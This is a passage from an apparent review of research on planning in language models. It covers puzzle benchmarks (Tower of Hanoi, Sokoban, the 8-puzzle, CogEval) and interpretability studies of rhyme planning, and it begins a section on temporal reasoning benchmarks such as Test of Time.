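The collapse is therefore real, but it is poor evidence about planning, because the Tower of Hanoi requires no search once a player knows the routine. To find which disk to move at step m, a player can write m in binary and find the position of the rightmost 1, counting from the right. Step 1 (1) moves the smallest disk, step 2 (10) the second smallest, step 3 (11) the smallest again and step 4 (100) the third smallest. If models fail equally with and without an algorithm in the prompt, they can't be failing because they need to find the algorithm. Sinha and colleagues therefore see the collapse as a failure of execution. Shojaee and colleagues also describe a weakness in following logical steps, so the two groups mainly disagree about whether to call the collapse a failure of reasoning.

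*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supports the execution account. In its version of the task, models had to write the first c moves for ten disks. The prompt gave the binary rule, and the disks had shuffled labels so that a memorised solution would not work. The fall in accuracy as c grew matched a model in which small random errors accumulate.

A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made over 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve, and with a constant rate the first error should come at about the same point in both. The errors also don't come simply from random token sampling, since DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse with eight disks when Shojaee and colleagues turned the randomness off.

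Voting is a more effective remedy. If a model is right 99% of the time at each step and its errors are independent, the majority of three attempts is right 99.97% of the time, which raises the success rate for 100 steps from 37% to 97%. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that sampled each step repeatedly and chose among the samples by voting. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. This shows that choosing the next move is well within a language model's ability, but the result was achieved by the whole system, and a single long answer has no voting to correct its errors.

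Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi. They usually got it right, though he ran only a few trials. A correct answer shows that the model can produce the routine, but the model may have learned it in training, since the program is a standard exercise for students.

### Corridors and sliding tiles

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) simplified it in *SokoBench* to isolate the effect of plan length. Their maps are corridors one square wide, with the player at one end, the goal at the other and a single box in between. The solution repeats the same move, so the only difficulty is getting the number of moves right. They tested DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and the open model GPT-oss 120B on corridors of 5 to 100 squares, each in four orientations. Accuracy declined consistently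 once the solution took more than 25 moves.

Monti and colleagues first called this a sign of a fundamental limit on forward planning. In the published version, they point instead to accumulated errors and difficulty counting characters, which fits their data much better. In a second experiment, GPT-5-mini only had to translate the map into PDDL for a classical planner to solve. This helped only modestly. The translation had a syntax error in only seven of 320 runs, but it often described a corridor of the wrong length, so the planner solved the wrong problem. Since the planner made no planning mistakes, these failures came from misreading the map.

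This may also be why GPT-5 solved 15 of the 45 far more complicated Sokoban tasks in Corrêa and colleagues' competition study. In PDDL, each square has a name, so the model doesn't have to count a row of identical characters. Monti and colleagues regard the corridors mainly as a sanity check.

The 8-puzzle tests planning more directly because no comparably simple routine solves it. The player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid with one gap until the numbers are in order. There are 181,440 solvable positions, and the hardest need 31 moves. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, tested four models on 50 random positions without tools. GPT-5-Thinking did best, solving 30% on the first attempt with a prompt that included worked examples of a search. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most one position with each prompt, and its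 most common mistake was an invalid move.

When a model failed, Schepanowski and Ling let it continue from the last valid position, up to three times. GPT-5-Thinking reached 68% when given an explanation of its mistake and the length of the shortest solution. Its solutions averaged 49 moves, where 21 would have been enough.

Schepanowski and Ling then tried to remove the need to track the board. A program listed the valid moves, the model chose one, and the program updated the board and asked again. No model solved any puzzle, and GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time. The two researchers take this as evidence of a planning deficit unrelated to tracking the board.

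That conclusion goes too far. In this setup the model has to plan again at every move, with only the current board, the valid moves and its previous move in the prompt. A solver that always found a shortest solution would get closer to the goal with each move, but one that finds valid, roundabout solutions could start on one, find a different one at the next call and undo its own progress. GPT-5-Thinking's long solutions suggest that it is the second kind of solver. A fair comparison would let the model write down its plan and reread it before the next move.

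### When a learned route stops working

Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at the 11-move river crossing with three pairs. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so the model may not have seen many. If they are right, familiarity may explain much of its success with the disks. In experiments by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro easily solved the same small crossings, so not all reasoning models fail at them.

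Psychologists had a similar problem with rats, because a rat that runs straight to the food may know the layout of the maze or may only have learned which way to turn. In Edward Tolman's experiments, rats that had explored a maze without any reward quickly found the shortest route when a reward appeared. This suggested that they had a cognitive map, a representation of how places connect that doesn't depend on a particular route. In later experiments, researchers changed part of the environment after animals or people had learned their way around, then checked whether their choices changed at once. The researchers changed the reward at a location (reward revaluation), changed where a path led (transition revaluation), or blocked the usual path (a detour test).

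A small example from Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, in *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and planning in Large Language Models with CogEval*, shows how this works. From a lobby, room 1 leads to room 3 and then to room 5, which contains $10. Room 2 leads to room 4 and then to room 6, which contains $50. Consider three learners that have taken both routes:

- The first stores how much money each choice in the lobby has brought, $10 for room 1 and $50 for room 2.
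- The second stores where each choice has led, and looks up what those rooms contain now.
- The third stores which room connects to which, and works out the best route whenever it has to choose.

Before their next choice in the lobby, the learners find out about a change. They see it directly in rooms 3 to 6, without walking there from the lobby. In the detour case they see a plan of the new rooms. The choices they then make, and the money they get, are as follows:

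| Change | Stored payoffs | Stored destinations | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | room 2, $50 | room 2, $50 | room 2, $50 |
| Room 5 now contains $100 | room 2, $50 | room 1, $100 | room 1, $100 |
| Room 3 now leads to 6, and room 4 to 5 | room 2, $10 | room 2, $10 | room 1, $50 |
| Room 2 is blocked, and a new room 7 leads through 8 to 6 | room 2, nothing | room 2, nothing | room 7, $50 |

Without a change, all three behave alike. A new reward makes only the learner that stores payoffs fail, while a new connection makes the one that stores destinations fail as well. The learner that Lind used to simulate ravens would also fail, because it updates the value of a choice only after making it. It would choose correctly after a few more trips from the lobby, so the test has to score the first choice after the change.

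### CogEval

Momennejad and colleagues published CogEval in 2023 and were, to their knowledge, the first to turn these experiments into prompts. They tested eight models, including GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1, on six graphs taken from experiments with people. The graphs ranged from two parallel corridors, as in the example, to dense clusters with few links between them. The same graph could represent rooms, acquaintances or objects, so a model couldn't succeed just by knowing about buildings. They used 15 kinds of task and gave the OpenAI models each prompt 30 times at each of three levels of randomness.

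The original experiments used images or videos, so the prompts are unlikely to have been in the training data. As a further check, Momennejad and colleagues referred GPT-4 to a figure in one of the original papers and asked it to draw the map, and it couldn't.

Results depended heavily on the graph, the task and the subject matter, but not on the level of randomness. GPT-4 averaged 0.99 out of 1 when the goal was one step away, 0.82 for two steps and 0.55 for three. Models did worse on a tree with seven nodes than on parallel corridors with twelve, so size alone doesn't explain the difficulty. The corridor prompts give every complete route, and a model has to alter only one step after a change, whereas the prompts for clustered graphs give single connections that the model has to assemble into a route.

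The models typically failed by inventing connections that did not exist, taking unnecessarily long routes, or going round in loops. GPT-4 invented connections in over 20% of its four-step plans. Asked for the shortest path to a place one cluster away, it failed in all 30 attempts with randomness turned off, and its success rate never exceeded 10% with randomness on. Yet the models could list the individual connections correctly when asked. Momennejad and colleagues conclude that the models retrieve routes from the prompt and have little or no ability to plan with a cognitive map.

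There is strong evidence that models plan poorly, but less that they do so because they rely on stored routes. A model using a stored route should do well before a change and badly after it. GPT-4 averaged 0.58 on finding the most rewarding path before any change, 0.67 after a change of reward, 0.60 after a change of connections and 0.55 on detours. Its score fell to 0.21 after one kind of reward change, which called for a new strategy, but otherwise did not drop much. These averages combine different graphs, so the comparison is rough, but GPT-4 seems to have had trouble finding good routes even before any change.

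In the examples, the right answer switches from room 2 to room 1 after either a change of reward or a change of connections, so a model that abandons its previous answer whenever the prompt mentions a change would get both right. Momennejad and colleagues had no human results for the written versions, so it is unclear how many mistakes people would make on the same prompts.

All eight models predate reasoning models, so the results may be out of date. Even in 2023, a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4's score on one kind of shortcut from 0.56 to 1.00, although it didn't help when the shortcut involved teleporting. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro consistently found shortest or nearly shortest plans for both block-stacking and graph-rewriting problems. In the block problems, the model's written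 reasoning showed it listing what was in the way of each block and dealing with it in order. This is more than reciting a route, but it doesn't show whether the model would revise a route after a path closes.

### Controls for execution and for stored routes

A test can separate planning from execution by measuring how often a model solves problems on its own and how often it correctly executes plans it is given. If a model solves 30% of problems and correctly executes 60% of comparable plans, it probably found the right plan in about half the cases. This estimate assumes that the model executes its own plans as reliably as those it is given, and it is unusable when the execution rate is close to zero. For example, if a model can't solve a ten-disk Tower of Hanoi even with the algorithm in the prompt, its failure provides no information about its planning.

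The test should also record the position after each move. *LEAD* (2026) does this for the Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with jumping checkers. Its prompts supply the best strategy, and the model writes down each move and the resulting state. If a move follows the strategy but the state is wrong, the model has lost track of the pieces. Keeping track of objects also matters in tests that ask what an event has removed.

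Tests of planning have to vary the length of a solution separately from the difficulty of finding it. In river-crossing puzzles with a boat for four, any number of pairs can cross by repeating a simple routine in which two pairs go over and one pair comes back. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this with 100 pairs and close to 200 crossings. It had far more trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, where the solution is much shorter but harder to find. Testers also have to check that every puzzle has a solution and give the model enough room to write it.

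To rule out stored routes, a test needs a new graph that changes after the model has shown it can find the best route. Rewards and connections should change separately, since a learner that stores destinations can handle new rewards. Some changes should leave the best choice unchanged. If room 5 goes from $10 to $20, room 2 is still the right answer, so a model that switches whenever something changes will get it wrong. The model should also list the connections after the change, because a model that has misread the new map can choose the wrong room even if it plans well.

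## Choosing a later word before writing the words that lead to it

The planning tests so far ask for a written plan, which a program can check move by move. But a model may also need to look ahead in ordinary writing, where no plan appears in the text. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and asked for a rhyming couplet. It continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the same line to Gemma-2-2B, a much smaller model from Google, which wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit."

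"Rabbit" and "habit" both rhyme with "grab it". A model could choose one of them at the start of the line and write towards it. It could also write a few plausible words about carrots and hunger, and look for a rhyme only when the line needs its last word. Improvising like this often works, because most lines can end in several ways. The finished couplet may look the same in both cases, so a good rhyme isn't evidence for either method.

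### Forward and backward planning

Forward planning means representing a later word before writing the words that lead to it. Backward planning means using that representation to choose those words. In the couplet, a model plans forward if it already represents "rabbit" at the line break. It plans backward if that representation leads it to write "like a starving".

Forward planning can occur without backward planning. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) illustrates this with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model might represent "Austin" as soon as it has read "Texas", and that representation might cause it to write "Austin" two words later. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so the word in between doesn't depend on the plan.

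Suppose that three programs complete the carrot couplet. The improviser ignores the rhyme until the last word, then looks back at "grab it" and finds a match. The forward planner picks "rabbit" at the line break and puts it at the end, without adjusting the words before it. The full planner picks "rabbit" and also writes towards it. Experiments on them would turn out as follows:

| Observation | Improviser | Forward planner | Full planner |
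|---|---|---|---|
| The line ends in a rhyme | yes | yes | yes |
| Altering the stored sound of "grab it" changes the rhyme | yes | yes | yes |
| Erasing "rabbit" at the line break changes the last word | no | yes | yes |
| Erasing "rabbit" also makes the middle of the line suit a new ending | no | no | yes |
| The middle of the line favours the rhyme even without the first line | no | no | yes |

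Altering the sound of "grab it" changes the rhyme in all three programs, because even the improviser must look up that sound before matching it. This matters because several experiments on real models intervene at that point.

### Tests that need only the text

The choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, so it can show whether a model takes that word into account. Hanna and Ameisen gave prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is" to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The expected noun is "accountant", so the next word should be "an".

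"A" is more common than "an" both in English and in the test set, so a model that always wrote "a" would get most items right. Hanna and Ameisen therefore scored the two articles separately. All five models got more than 80% of the "a" items right, but only the largest did so on the "an" items. The two smallest models always wrote "a".

A model might also fail because it can't work out the noun. A similar task with verbs checks for this. "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there" should continue with "is", because one dog remains. Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters wrote things like "there are 1 dog". They could work out the number but didn't use it to choose the verb before it.

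Success is harder to interpret because a model can produce the same output whether or not it has chosen a noun. Suppose a model would call the person an accountant with a probability of 50%, an auditor with 20% and a bookkeeper with 30%. If it predicts text well, it should write "an" with a probability of 50% + 20% = 70%, which it can do without having chosen between "accountant" and "auditor". It may even have learned that phrases about financial records tend to come before "an", without representing any noun.

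In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) devised a test of backward planning in rhymes that needs only the model's text. They had 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, write second lines for couplets in ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight". Then they removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the same model to supply a new last word. For example, one model had written "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". If it had chosen the earlier words to lead to the rhyme, it should complete "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick", or another word that rhymes with it, unusually often.

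All 23 models produced the original rhyme again more often than chance. Maar and colleagues estimated chance from how often each model produced rhymes from the other families, so the fact that some rhymes are common can't explain the result, at least on average.

The test doesn't rule out an effect of the topic. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, so a model that improvises may write a second line about darkness too, and "light" or "bright" may then fit the ending without any planning. The test can also miss planning. A model that plans to end on "rabbit" may write "His hunger was like a starving", which seems more likely to continue with "wolf" or "dog". A score based on the regenerated word would then show little evidence of the plan.

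### Probes and interventions

To separate these possibilities, researchers have to examine the model's activations, because any plan the model hasn't written down would have to be there. Activations are the long list of numbers that a model computes for each token and revises in a series of layers. Gemma-3-27B, for example, has 5,376 numbers per token and 62 layers. When a model computes the activations for a later token, it can draw on those of earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention.

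A probe is a small statistical model trained to predict a piece of information from a language model's activations. To test for planning, researchers record the activations at the line break in many couplets, along with each couplet's last word. They train the probe on some of the couplets and check whether it can predict the last word of the others.

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on 1,000 couplets and tested them on 200 others. The last word came about eight tokens after the line break on average. In ordinary text, a probe predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, but in couplets the probes at the line break did far better. At least in the larger models, they also outperformed probes at the first word of the new line. In Gemma-3, the largest gap between the two positions grew from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters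 to 38 at 27 billion.

A probe could predict a couplet's last word from the activations at the line break even if the larger models haven't chosen their rhymes by then. The line break comes just after "grab it", so its activations may simply include a copy of that sound. A probe trained on many couplets with that kind of ending can learn that "rabbit" and "habit" often follow. Its prediction would then rely on rhymes learned in its own training, and the model might never use the copied sound.

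Hanna and Ameisen make the same point with a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict the model's outputs far in advance because the current number determines all the later ones, even though the model needs only the previous number to write each one.

This affects how to read *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, in which Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to guess the heights of random British adults, 60 in a row, starting from 69 different first values. They then tried to predict later guesses from earlier activations. The predictions got much worse the further ahead the guess was, which they interpret as short-range planning. But when they fixed the distance at eight tokens, or about three guesses, the predictions improved as the list grew. By the end, the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the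 variation in later guesses for Llama and nearly all of it for Qwen.

Yan and colleagues argue that a prompt written by a person leaves it unclear which continuation is appropriate, so the model's early plans change. The model's own text is closer to what it would predict, so the plan stabilises as this text accumulates. However, they had turned off the randomness in the model's choice of tokens, which can lead a model into a repeating pattern. Its later numbers then become predictable in the same way as the counting model's. The rise in predictability fits both explanations, and the researchers didn't alter the activations to test whether the numbers depended on them.

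In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues gave the models 64 numbers drawn at random around a fixed average and asked them to continue. They then repeated the request with the model's own 64 numbers as the examples. When given its own numbers, Llama produced a first new number that was on average closer to the true average in five of seven conditions and further away in the other two. Qwen showed no statistically significant difference in any condition. These results are weak support for the idea that models plan better from their own text, and they concern bias in the first number rather than preparation for a later one.

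To test whether a model uses information, researchers have to change it and watch the text. In steering, they add something to the activations or subtract something from them while the model writes. Maar and colleagues, for instance, moved a model from one rhyme to another with

h′ = h + 1.5 (m₂ − m₁)

where h is the list of activations at one token in one layer, m₁ is the average of such lists over lines with the original rhyme, and m₂ is the average over lines with the new one. In activation patching, researchers replace the activations at one position with those recorded from a different text. If either kind of change to an early token alters a later word in the predicted way, the model was using something at that token, or at least can use it.

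Interventions make the evidence from the choice between "a" and "an" much stronger. Hanna and Ameisen broke the activations down into features, patterns that each go with a particular word or idea. When the Qwen3 models reached the word "is" in the prompt about financial records, features for "accountant" were already active. Setting such features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had been right, and multiplying them by five made the models more likely to write it where they had been wrong. Neither change had much effect on items that needed "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

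A feature for "accountant" might directly promote "an" because the two words often occur together. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by holding all other features fixed, and the feature's effect on "an" became much weaker. Most of the effect therefore passes through other features that promote the article. They also considered whether the models treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but that seems unlikely for "there is 1 dog".

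Maar and colleagues found the same kind of effect in answers to questions. Across the 23 models, steering from "elephant" towards "whale" at the question mark made the models write "an" less often and "a" more often. There is therefore good evidence that models take the next noun into account when they choose the article, though in a couplet the planned word may be seven or eight words away.

### The carrot couplet in Haiku and Gemma

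The strongest evidence for planning over a whole line comes from experiments Anthropic researchers published in 2025. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead of "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The words leading to the rhyme also changed to fit the new ending. Of the three imaginary programs, only the full planner would behave this way.

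The researchers also suppressed both candidate words and added a feature for "green", testing one token position at a time. The last word changed only when they intervened at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, adding a chosen word's feature at the line break made the line end with that word in 70% of cases.

Adding "green" shows that Haiku can write towards a word that researchers have inserted. Only suppressing a planned word shows that Haiku was relying on a word it had chosen itself, and the published evidence for this consists of a few examples. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. Their method may have missed the features in the rest, or Haiku may not have planned those lines.

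Nainani and colleagues used a stricter procedure to look for the same process in Gemma-2-2B. They count a feature as planning if it promotes a specific later word and if suppressing it early changes the next word, changes at least one word in between, and prevents the later word from appearing. They count a feature as improvisation if it affects the later word only just before it appears.

No feature met the criteria for planning when Gemma wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Two groups of features seemed to produce the rhyme. One responds to sounds such as "et", and the other to compulsion, as in "must" and "had to grab". Together they point to "habit", since a habit is something one feels compelled to do. The features that promote this word had an effect only at the last position, so Gemma appears to have improvised the rhyme, though it is as good as Haiku's.

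This result comes from a single couplet. The criteria also require a feature for a specific word, so they would miss a model that planned to end on a word that sounds like "grab it" but hadn't decided which one. Nainani and colleagues did find planning in the same model, Gemma-2-2B, on programming tasks. One task was to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which a program does with an extra instruction containing the number 1, because the count starts at 0. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the instruction. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead, and the program failed its test. On other tasks the model improvised, and sometimes it switched between planning and improvising within a task.

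### Where a model gets the rhyme from

Maar and colleagues found that all 23 of their models respond to steering at the last word of the first line. If that line ends in "wing" and they steer towards "-ight", the second line tends to end in a word like "light". In most models, the new rhyme appeared about as often as the normal rhyme did without steering. Maar and colleagues take this as evidence of forward planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters.

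An effect from steering at "wing" isn't by itself evidence of planning, because steering there alters the model's record of a sound that has already occurred, and a model that improvises the rhyme would use that record too. An effect from steering at the line break would be stronger evidence, since the line break has no sound of its own. Maar and colleagues found a pronounced effect there only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

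Ma and Rui reached a similar result with activation patching. They used pairs of first lines that end in words of similar meaning but different sound, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line with "fear". Since the topic barely changes, a new rhyme must come mainly from the sound. In one example, they put the activations for "fear" in place of those for "fright", and the model went on "and hoped that someone would appear". The table shows how often the second line took on the other rhyme when they replaced the activations in all layers at once, in 100 attempts per entry:

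| Model | Replaced at the last word | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

The probes had found information about the rhyme at the line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B as well, but replacing it had almost no effect on what these models wrote. They seem to get the rhyme from the last word of the first line each time they use it. This is the clearest case of information that predicts a later word without helping to produce it.

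In Gemma-3-27B, information about the rhyme moves from the line's last word to the line break at around layer 30. Replacing the activations at the last word changes the rhyme before that layer, and replacing those at the line break changes it afterwards. Ma and Rui traced most of the transfer to five attention heads, small components that copy information between tokens. When they changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, the rhyme changed in 57% of cases, compared with 63% when they replaced all the activations at the line break in the layer where that worked best.

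It's unclear whether this is planning. The five heads read from the last word of the first line, so they may be copying its sound to a position where it is available to later tokens. Haiku had features for particular words at the line break, but Ma and Rui's experiment doesn't show whether Gemma-3-27B does. They counted only which rhyme the line ended on, so their results provide little evidence about whether the middle of the line led up to it.

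### Why a failed intervention is hard to interpret

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce Anthropic's result at the line break in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In one test, three of these models wrote the last line of a four-line poem. At the line break before that line, Jacopin suppressed the features for the poem's natural rhyme and added a feature for another word. In Gemma 2 2B, the natural rhyme was with "about" and the added word was "around".

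The intervention made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines but hardly changed the rhyme, which was its intended target. A typical result was "Around the beach he soon found out." The number of lines that ended in a rhyme with "around" rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but this count includes lines that begin and end with "around". Among lines that did not contain the word, the number fell from 20 to none.

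These features may have been the wrong ones. Anthropic's researchers started from a finished line and traced which features had led to its last word. Jacopin had no such tool for these models and searched instead for features that directly promote rhyming words. Such a feature may just mean "write this word now". Jacopin therefore ran another test on Gemma 2 2B that did not rely on features, replacing all the activations at the line break with those from a poem that was identical up to that point except for the last word of the third line, which had a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 new lines took on the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement.

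This is good evidence that Gemma 2 2B doesn't take its rhyme from the line break, but it doesn't show that the model improvises. Jacopin left the last word of the third line unchanged, so the model could still get the old rhyme from that word, as most of Ma and Rui's models appear to do. Testing only the line break can't distinguish a model that doesn't plan from one that stores its plan somewhere else.

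Finding a single position where steering works is evidence of planning only if that position lies well before the word it affects. In Jacopin's simpler tests, where the prompt stopped just before the rhyming word, steering worked at only one position in each model, as it had in Haiku. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, where the activations feed almost directly into the next word. Features chosen at random also had their strongest effects there, although those effects were far smaller.

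The results also depend on the steering strength and on which feature researchers add. The best strength in Jacopin's tests ranged from 1 to 25, and Anthropic did not document the strength it had used. In one Qwen3 model, adding a different feature for the same rhyme raised the effect from 3.5 times the original probability to 33,860 times, but the original probability was so small that the model would still have written the word less than 1% of the time. Maar and colleagues used a multiplier of 1.5 for all their models, but Jacopin found that the vectors differ in size, from 4 in a small Llama model to 116 in Gemma 2 2B, so equal multipliers don't produce equally strong interventions.

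### Does the middle of the line lead to the rhyme?

In separate tests of Qwen3 models on couplets, Maar and colleagues find backward planning in every model, but Hanna and Ameisen find little, even with 14 billion parameters.

Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time. This is a substantial effect, since the largest model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without steering, and they call it forward planning. The words in the middle of the second line also changed.

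To test whether these changes helped, they removed the last word from the line written under steering and from the line written without it, then had the model complete both while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered line had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have found that rhyme more easily there, but it did about equally well with both. When they turned the steering off, the model still completed the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

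This result fits how the models process the couplet. They begin the second line with little sign of a plan. Near its end, features that mark the approaching end of a line become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. The sound of that ending starts to influence the choice of words only then. In the carrot couplet, such a model would write most of the line before "grab it" had much effect. This is close to what the improviser does, and "forward planning" is a loose description of it, since the features at the end of the first line represent a sound the model has already read.

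Maar and colleagues used a more sensitive test. They removed the first line, so the model could no longer look up the original rhyme, and they didn't steer while it supplied the new last word, so even a slight preference in the middle of the line could show up. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and either steered strongly towards one rhyme or let the model read the other. Either influence may be strong enough to hide a slight preference. The two findings, "above chance" and "little planning", may describe the same behaviour if the middle of the line helps a little.

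Maar and colleagues also address the worry about topics. They generated second lines under steering, with the first line unchanged, then removed the first line and had the model regenerate the last word. The model produced the new rhyme about as often as it had produced the original rhyme in unsteered lines. The first line's topic can't explain this, because the first line was the same. The steering vector might carry some meaning of its own, because lines that end in "-ight" probably mention light and night more often than other lines do. Word pairs with similar meanings but different rhymes, like "fright" and "fear", would be a stricter control.

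The preparation may also cover only the last few words. The couplet about a brick house ended in "enduring every trick", and steering the model towards "-ain" changed this to "enduring sun and rain". The two versions diverge only after "enduring", and "sun and" is most of what leads to "rain". In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry much of the rhyme information. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout, but they usually affect the choice of words only towards the end of the second.

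Hanna and Ameisen found something similar in a small minority of Qwen3's couplets. For example, a feature for "night" became active before the model wrote "in the night". When they strengthened such features while models continued simple children's stories, the models often wrote the word itself. The text stayed coherent and led up to the word with a fitting phrase in only a few cases, more of them in the larger models. This is backward planning over two or three words. Larger open models seem to do it more, and most of the evidence from open models concerns similarly short distances.

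Haiku's choice of "rabbit" before writing the line that ends with it remains the best example of planning over a full line. Haiku may differ from the open models because it is larger. Jacopin estimates that it is 100 to 1,000 times the size of the models in his study. Training may matter too, since Gemma-3-27B uses the line break and the larger Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. The studies also used different methods, and outside researchers can't apply theirs to Haiku because they have no access to its activations. They could still give a commercial model second lines it wrote earlier, with the first line and the last word removed, and count how often it fills in the same rhyming word.

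## Reasoning about order, dates and durations in a text

A couplet can end well in many ways, but a question about dates usually has one right answer, which a short program can compute. Researchers can therefore generate new questions on time in bulk and mark the answers automatically. The questions ask for five main things:

- The order of events, as in the item about Ana's move to Lisbon.
- A date. A driving licence expires on 18 May 2017, and its holder can renew it up to 117 days in advance. The earliest possible day is 21 January.
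- A duration, such as the number of days between two births.
- An overlap, such as the hours when two people are both free.
- A fact that holds only for a period, such as who coached a football club in May 2023.

The model can work out the order, dates and durations of events from the text and some general knowledge, such as the lengths of the months. Determining today's date, or how long a conversation has lasted, is a separate problem.

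### Thirteen relations between two periods

In 1983 the computer scientist James Allen published a way to reason about periods without knowing their dates. Let a period X start at Xₛ and end at Xₑ, with Xₛ < Xₑ. Exactly one of 13 relations then holds between any two periods X and Y. Six of them have an inverse, which swaps X and Y:

| Relation of X to Y | Condition | Inverse |
|---|---|---|
| before | Xₑ < Yₛ | after |
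| meets | Xₑ = Yₛ | met by |
| overlaps | Xₛ < Yₛ < Xₑ < Yₑ | overlapped by |
| starts | Xₛ = Yₛ and Xₑ < Yₑ | started by |
| during | Yₛ < Xₛ and Xₑ < Yₑ | contains |
| finishes | Yₛ < Xₛ and Xₑ = Yₑ | finished by |
| equals | Xₛ = Yₛ and Xₑ = Yₑ | (the same) |

Suppose a concert takes place during a festival, and the festival is before an election. The concert ends before the festival does, and the festival ends before the election starts, so a reader can infer that the concert is before the election, even though the text doesn't state this.

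Two relations often leave several possibilities for a third. Suppose a festival F overlaps a heatwave H, and the heatwave overlaps a strike S. Then Fₛ < Hₛ < Sₛ and Fₑ < Hₑ < Sₑ, so the festival starts before the strike starts and ends before the strike ends. But the festival may end before the strike starts ("before"), at the moment it starts ("meets") or after it starts ("overlaps"). If the text adds that a concert C took place during both the festival and the strike, then Sₛ < Cₛ < Cₑ < Fₑ, and only "overlaps" remains. A program can apply this reasoning to every group of three events until it can't rule out anything more.

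### Remembering the order or working it out

A model asked whether the Moon landing or the fall of the Berlin Wall came first may recall the years 1969 and 1989 and compare them. It may also answer without using the years, if many texts in its training data mention the events in that order. Neither method helps with invented events, as in this question: "E12 ended three years before E30 began. E8 began in the same year as E30. Which came first, E12 or E8?"

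*Test of Time* (Fatemi, Kazemi and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a question about the head coaches of Chelsea, a football club. The prompt lists five coaches with their dates, latest first, and asks who came before Pochettino, who took over in July 2023. The answer is Lampard, whose second spell ran from April to June 2023. But the list gives both of Lampard's spells together, further down, and the line after Pochettino's belongs to Potter. Gemini Advanced correctly named Lampard, but when the coaches were called E1 to E5 instead, it chose E4, which stood for Potter.

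A single pair of answers can't prove that the model remembered the coaches, since it may have misread the second list by chance. But the mistake does suggest that the model relied on a surface pattern. The list runs backwards in time, so the previous coach is usually on the next line.

Replacing names doesn't always prevent recall. The dates in the second list are still Chelsea's, and a model trained on text about football might recognise them. An earlier dataset used a language model to invent realistic replacement names. Fatemi and colleagues object that a model could guess the original names from the surrounding facts, and that an invented name may turn out to be real, which can make the statement false.

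### How Test of Time works

Fatemi and colleagues therefore generated the dates as well as the names for the main part of their benchmark. A program draws a graph with 5 to 30 points, each standing for an entity such as E69. It labels each link with one to three relations, such as R17, and gives each relation a start and an end. The text then lists facts of this kind:

- E4 was the R2 of E9 from 1951 to 1956.
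- E1 was the R5 of E9 from 1949 to 1953.
- E7 was the R2 of E9 from 1944 to 1951.
- E3 was the R2 of E9 from 1956 to 1960.

Immediately before E4, which entity was the R2 of E9? The answer is E7. E1 started later than E7, but in a different relation.

The benchmark has 2,800 questions, ten for each combination of seven types of graph, eight types of question and five ways to order the facts. The graphs include stars, in which one entity links to all the others, and complete graphs, in which every entity links to every other. One type takes its structure from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and replaces the original names with generic ones.

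Fatemi and colleagues call this the semantic part because it is supposed to test the logic of time without calculation. The arithmetic part has 1,850 questions about things like time zones, schedules and ages. Fifteen annotators expanded an initial set of questions, and the researchers turned each question into a small program that fills in new values and computes the answer. Two of the eight semantic question types also involve arithmetic, as Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, a study that challenges the distinction between the two parts.

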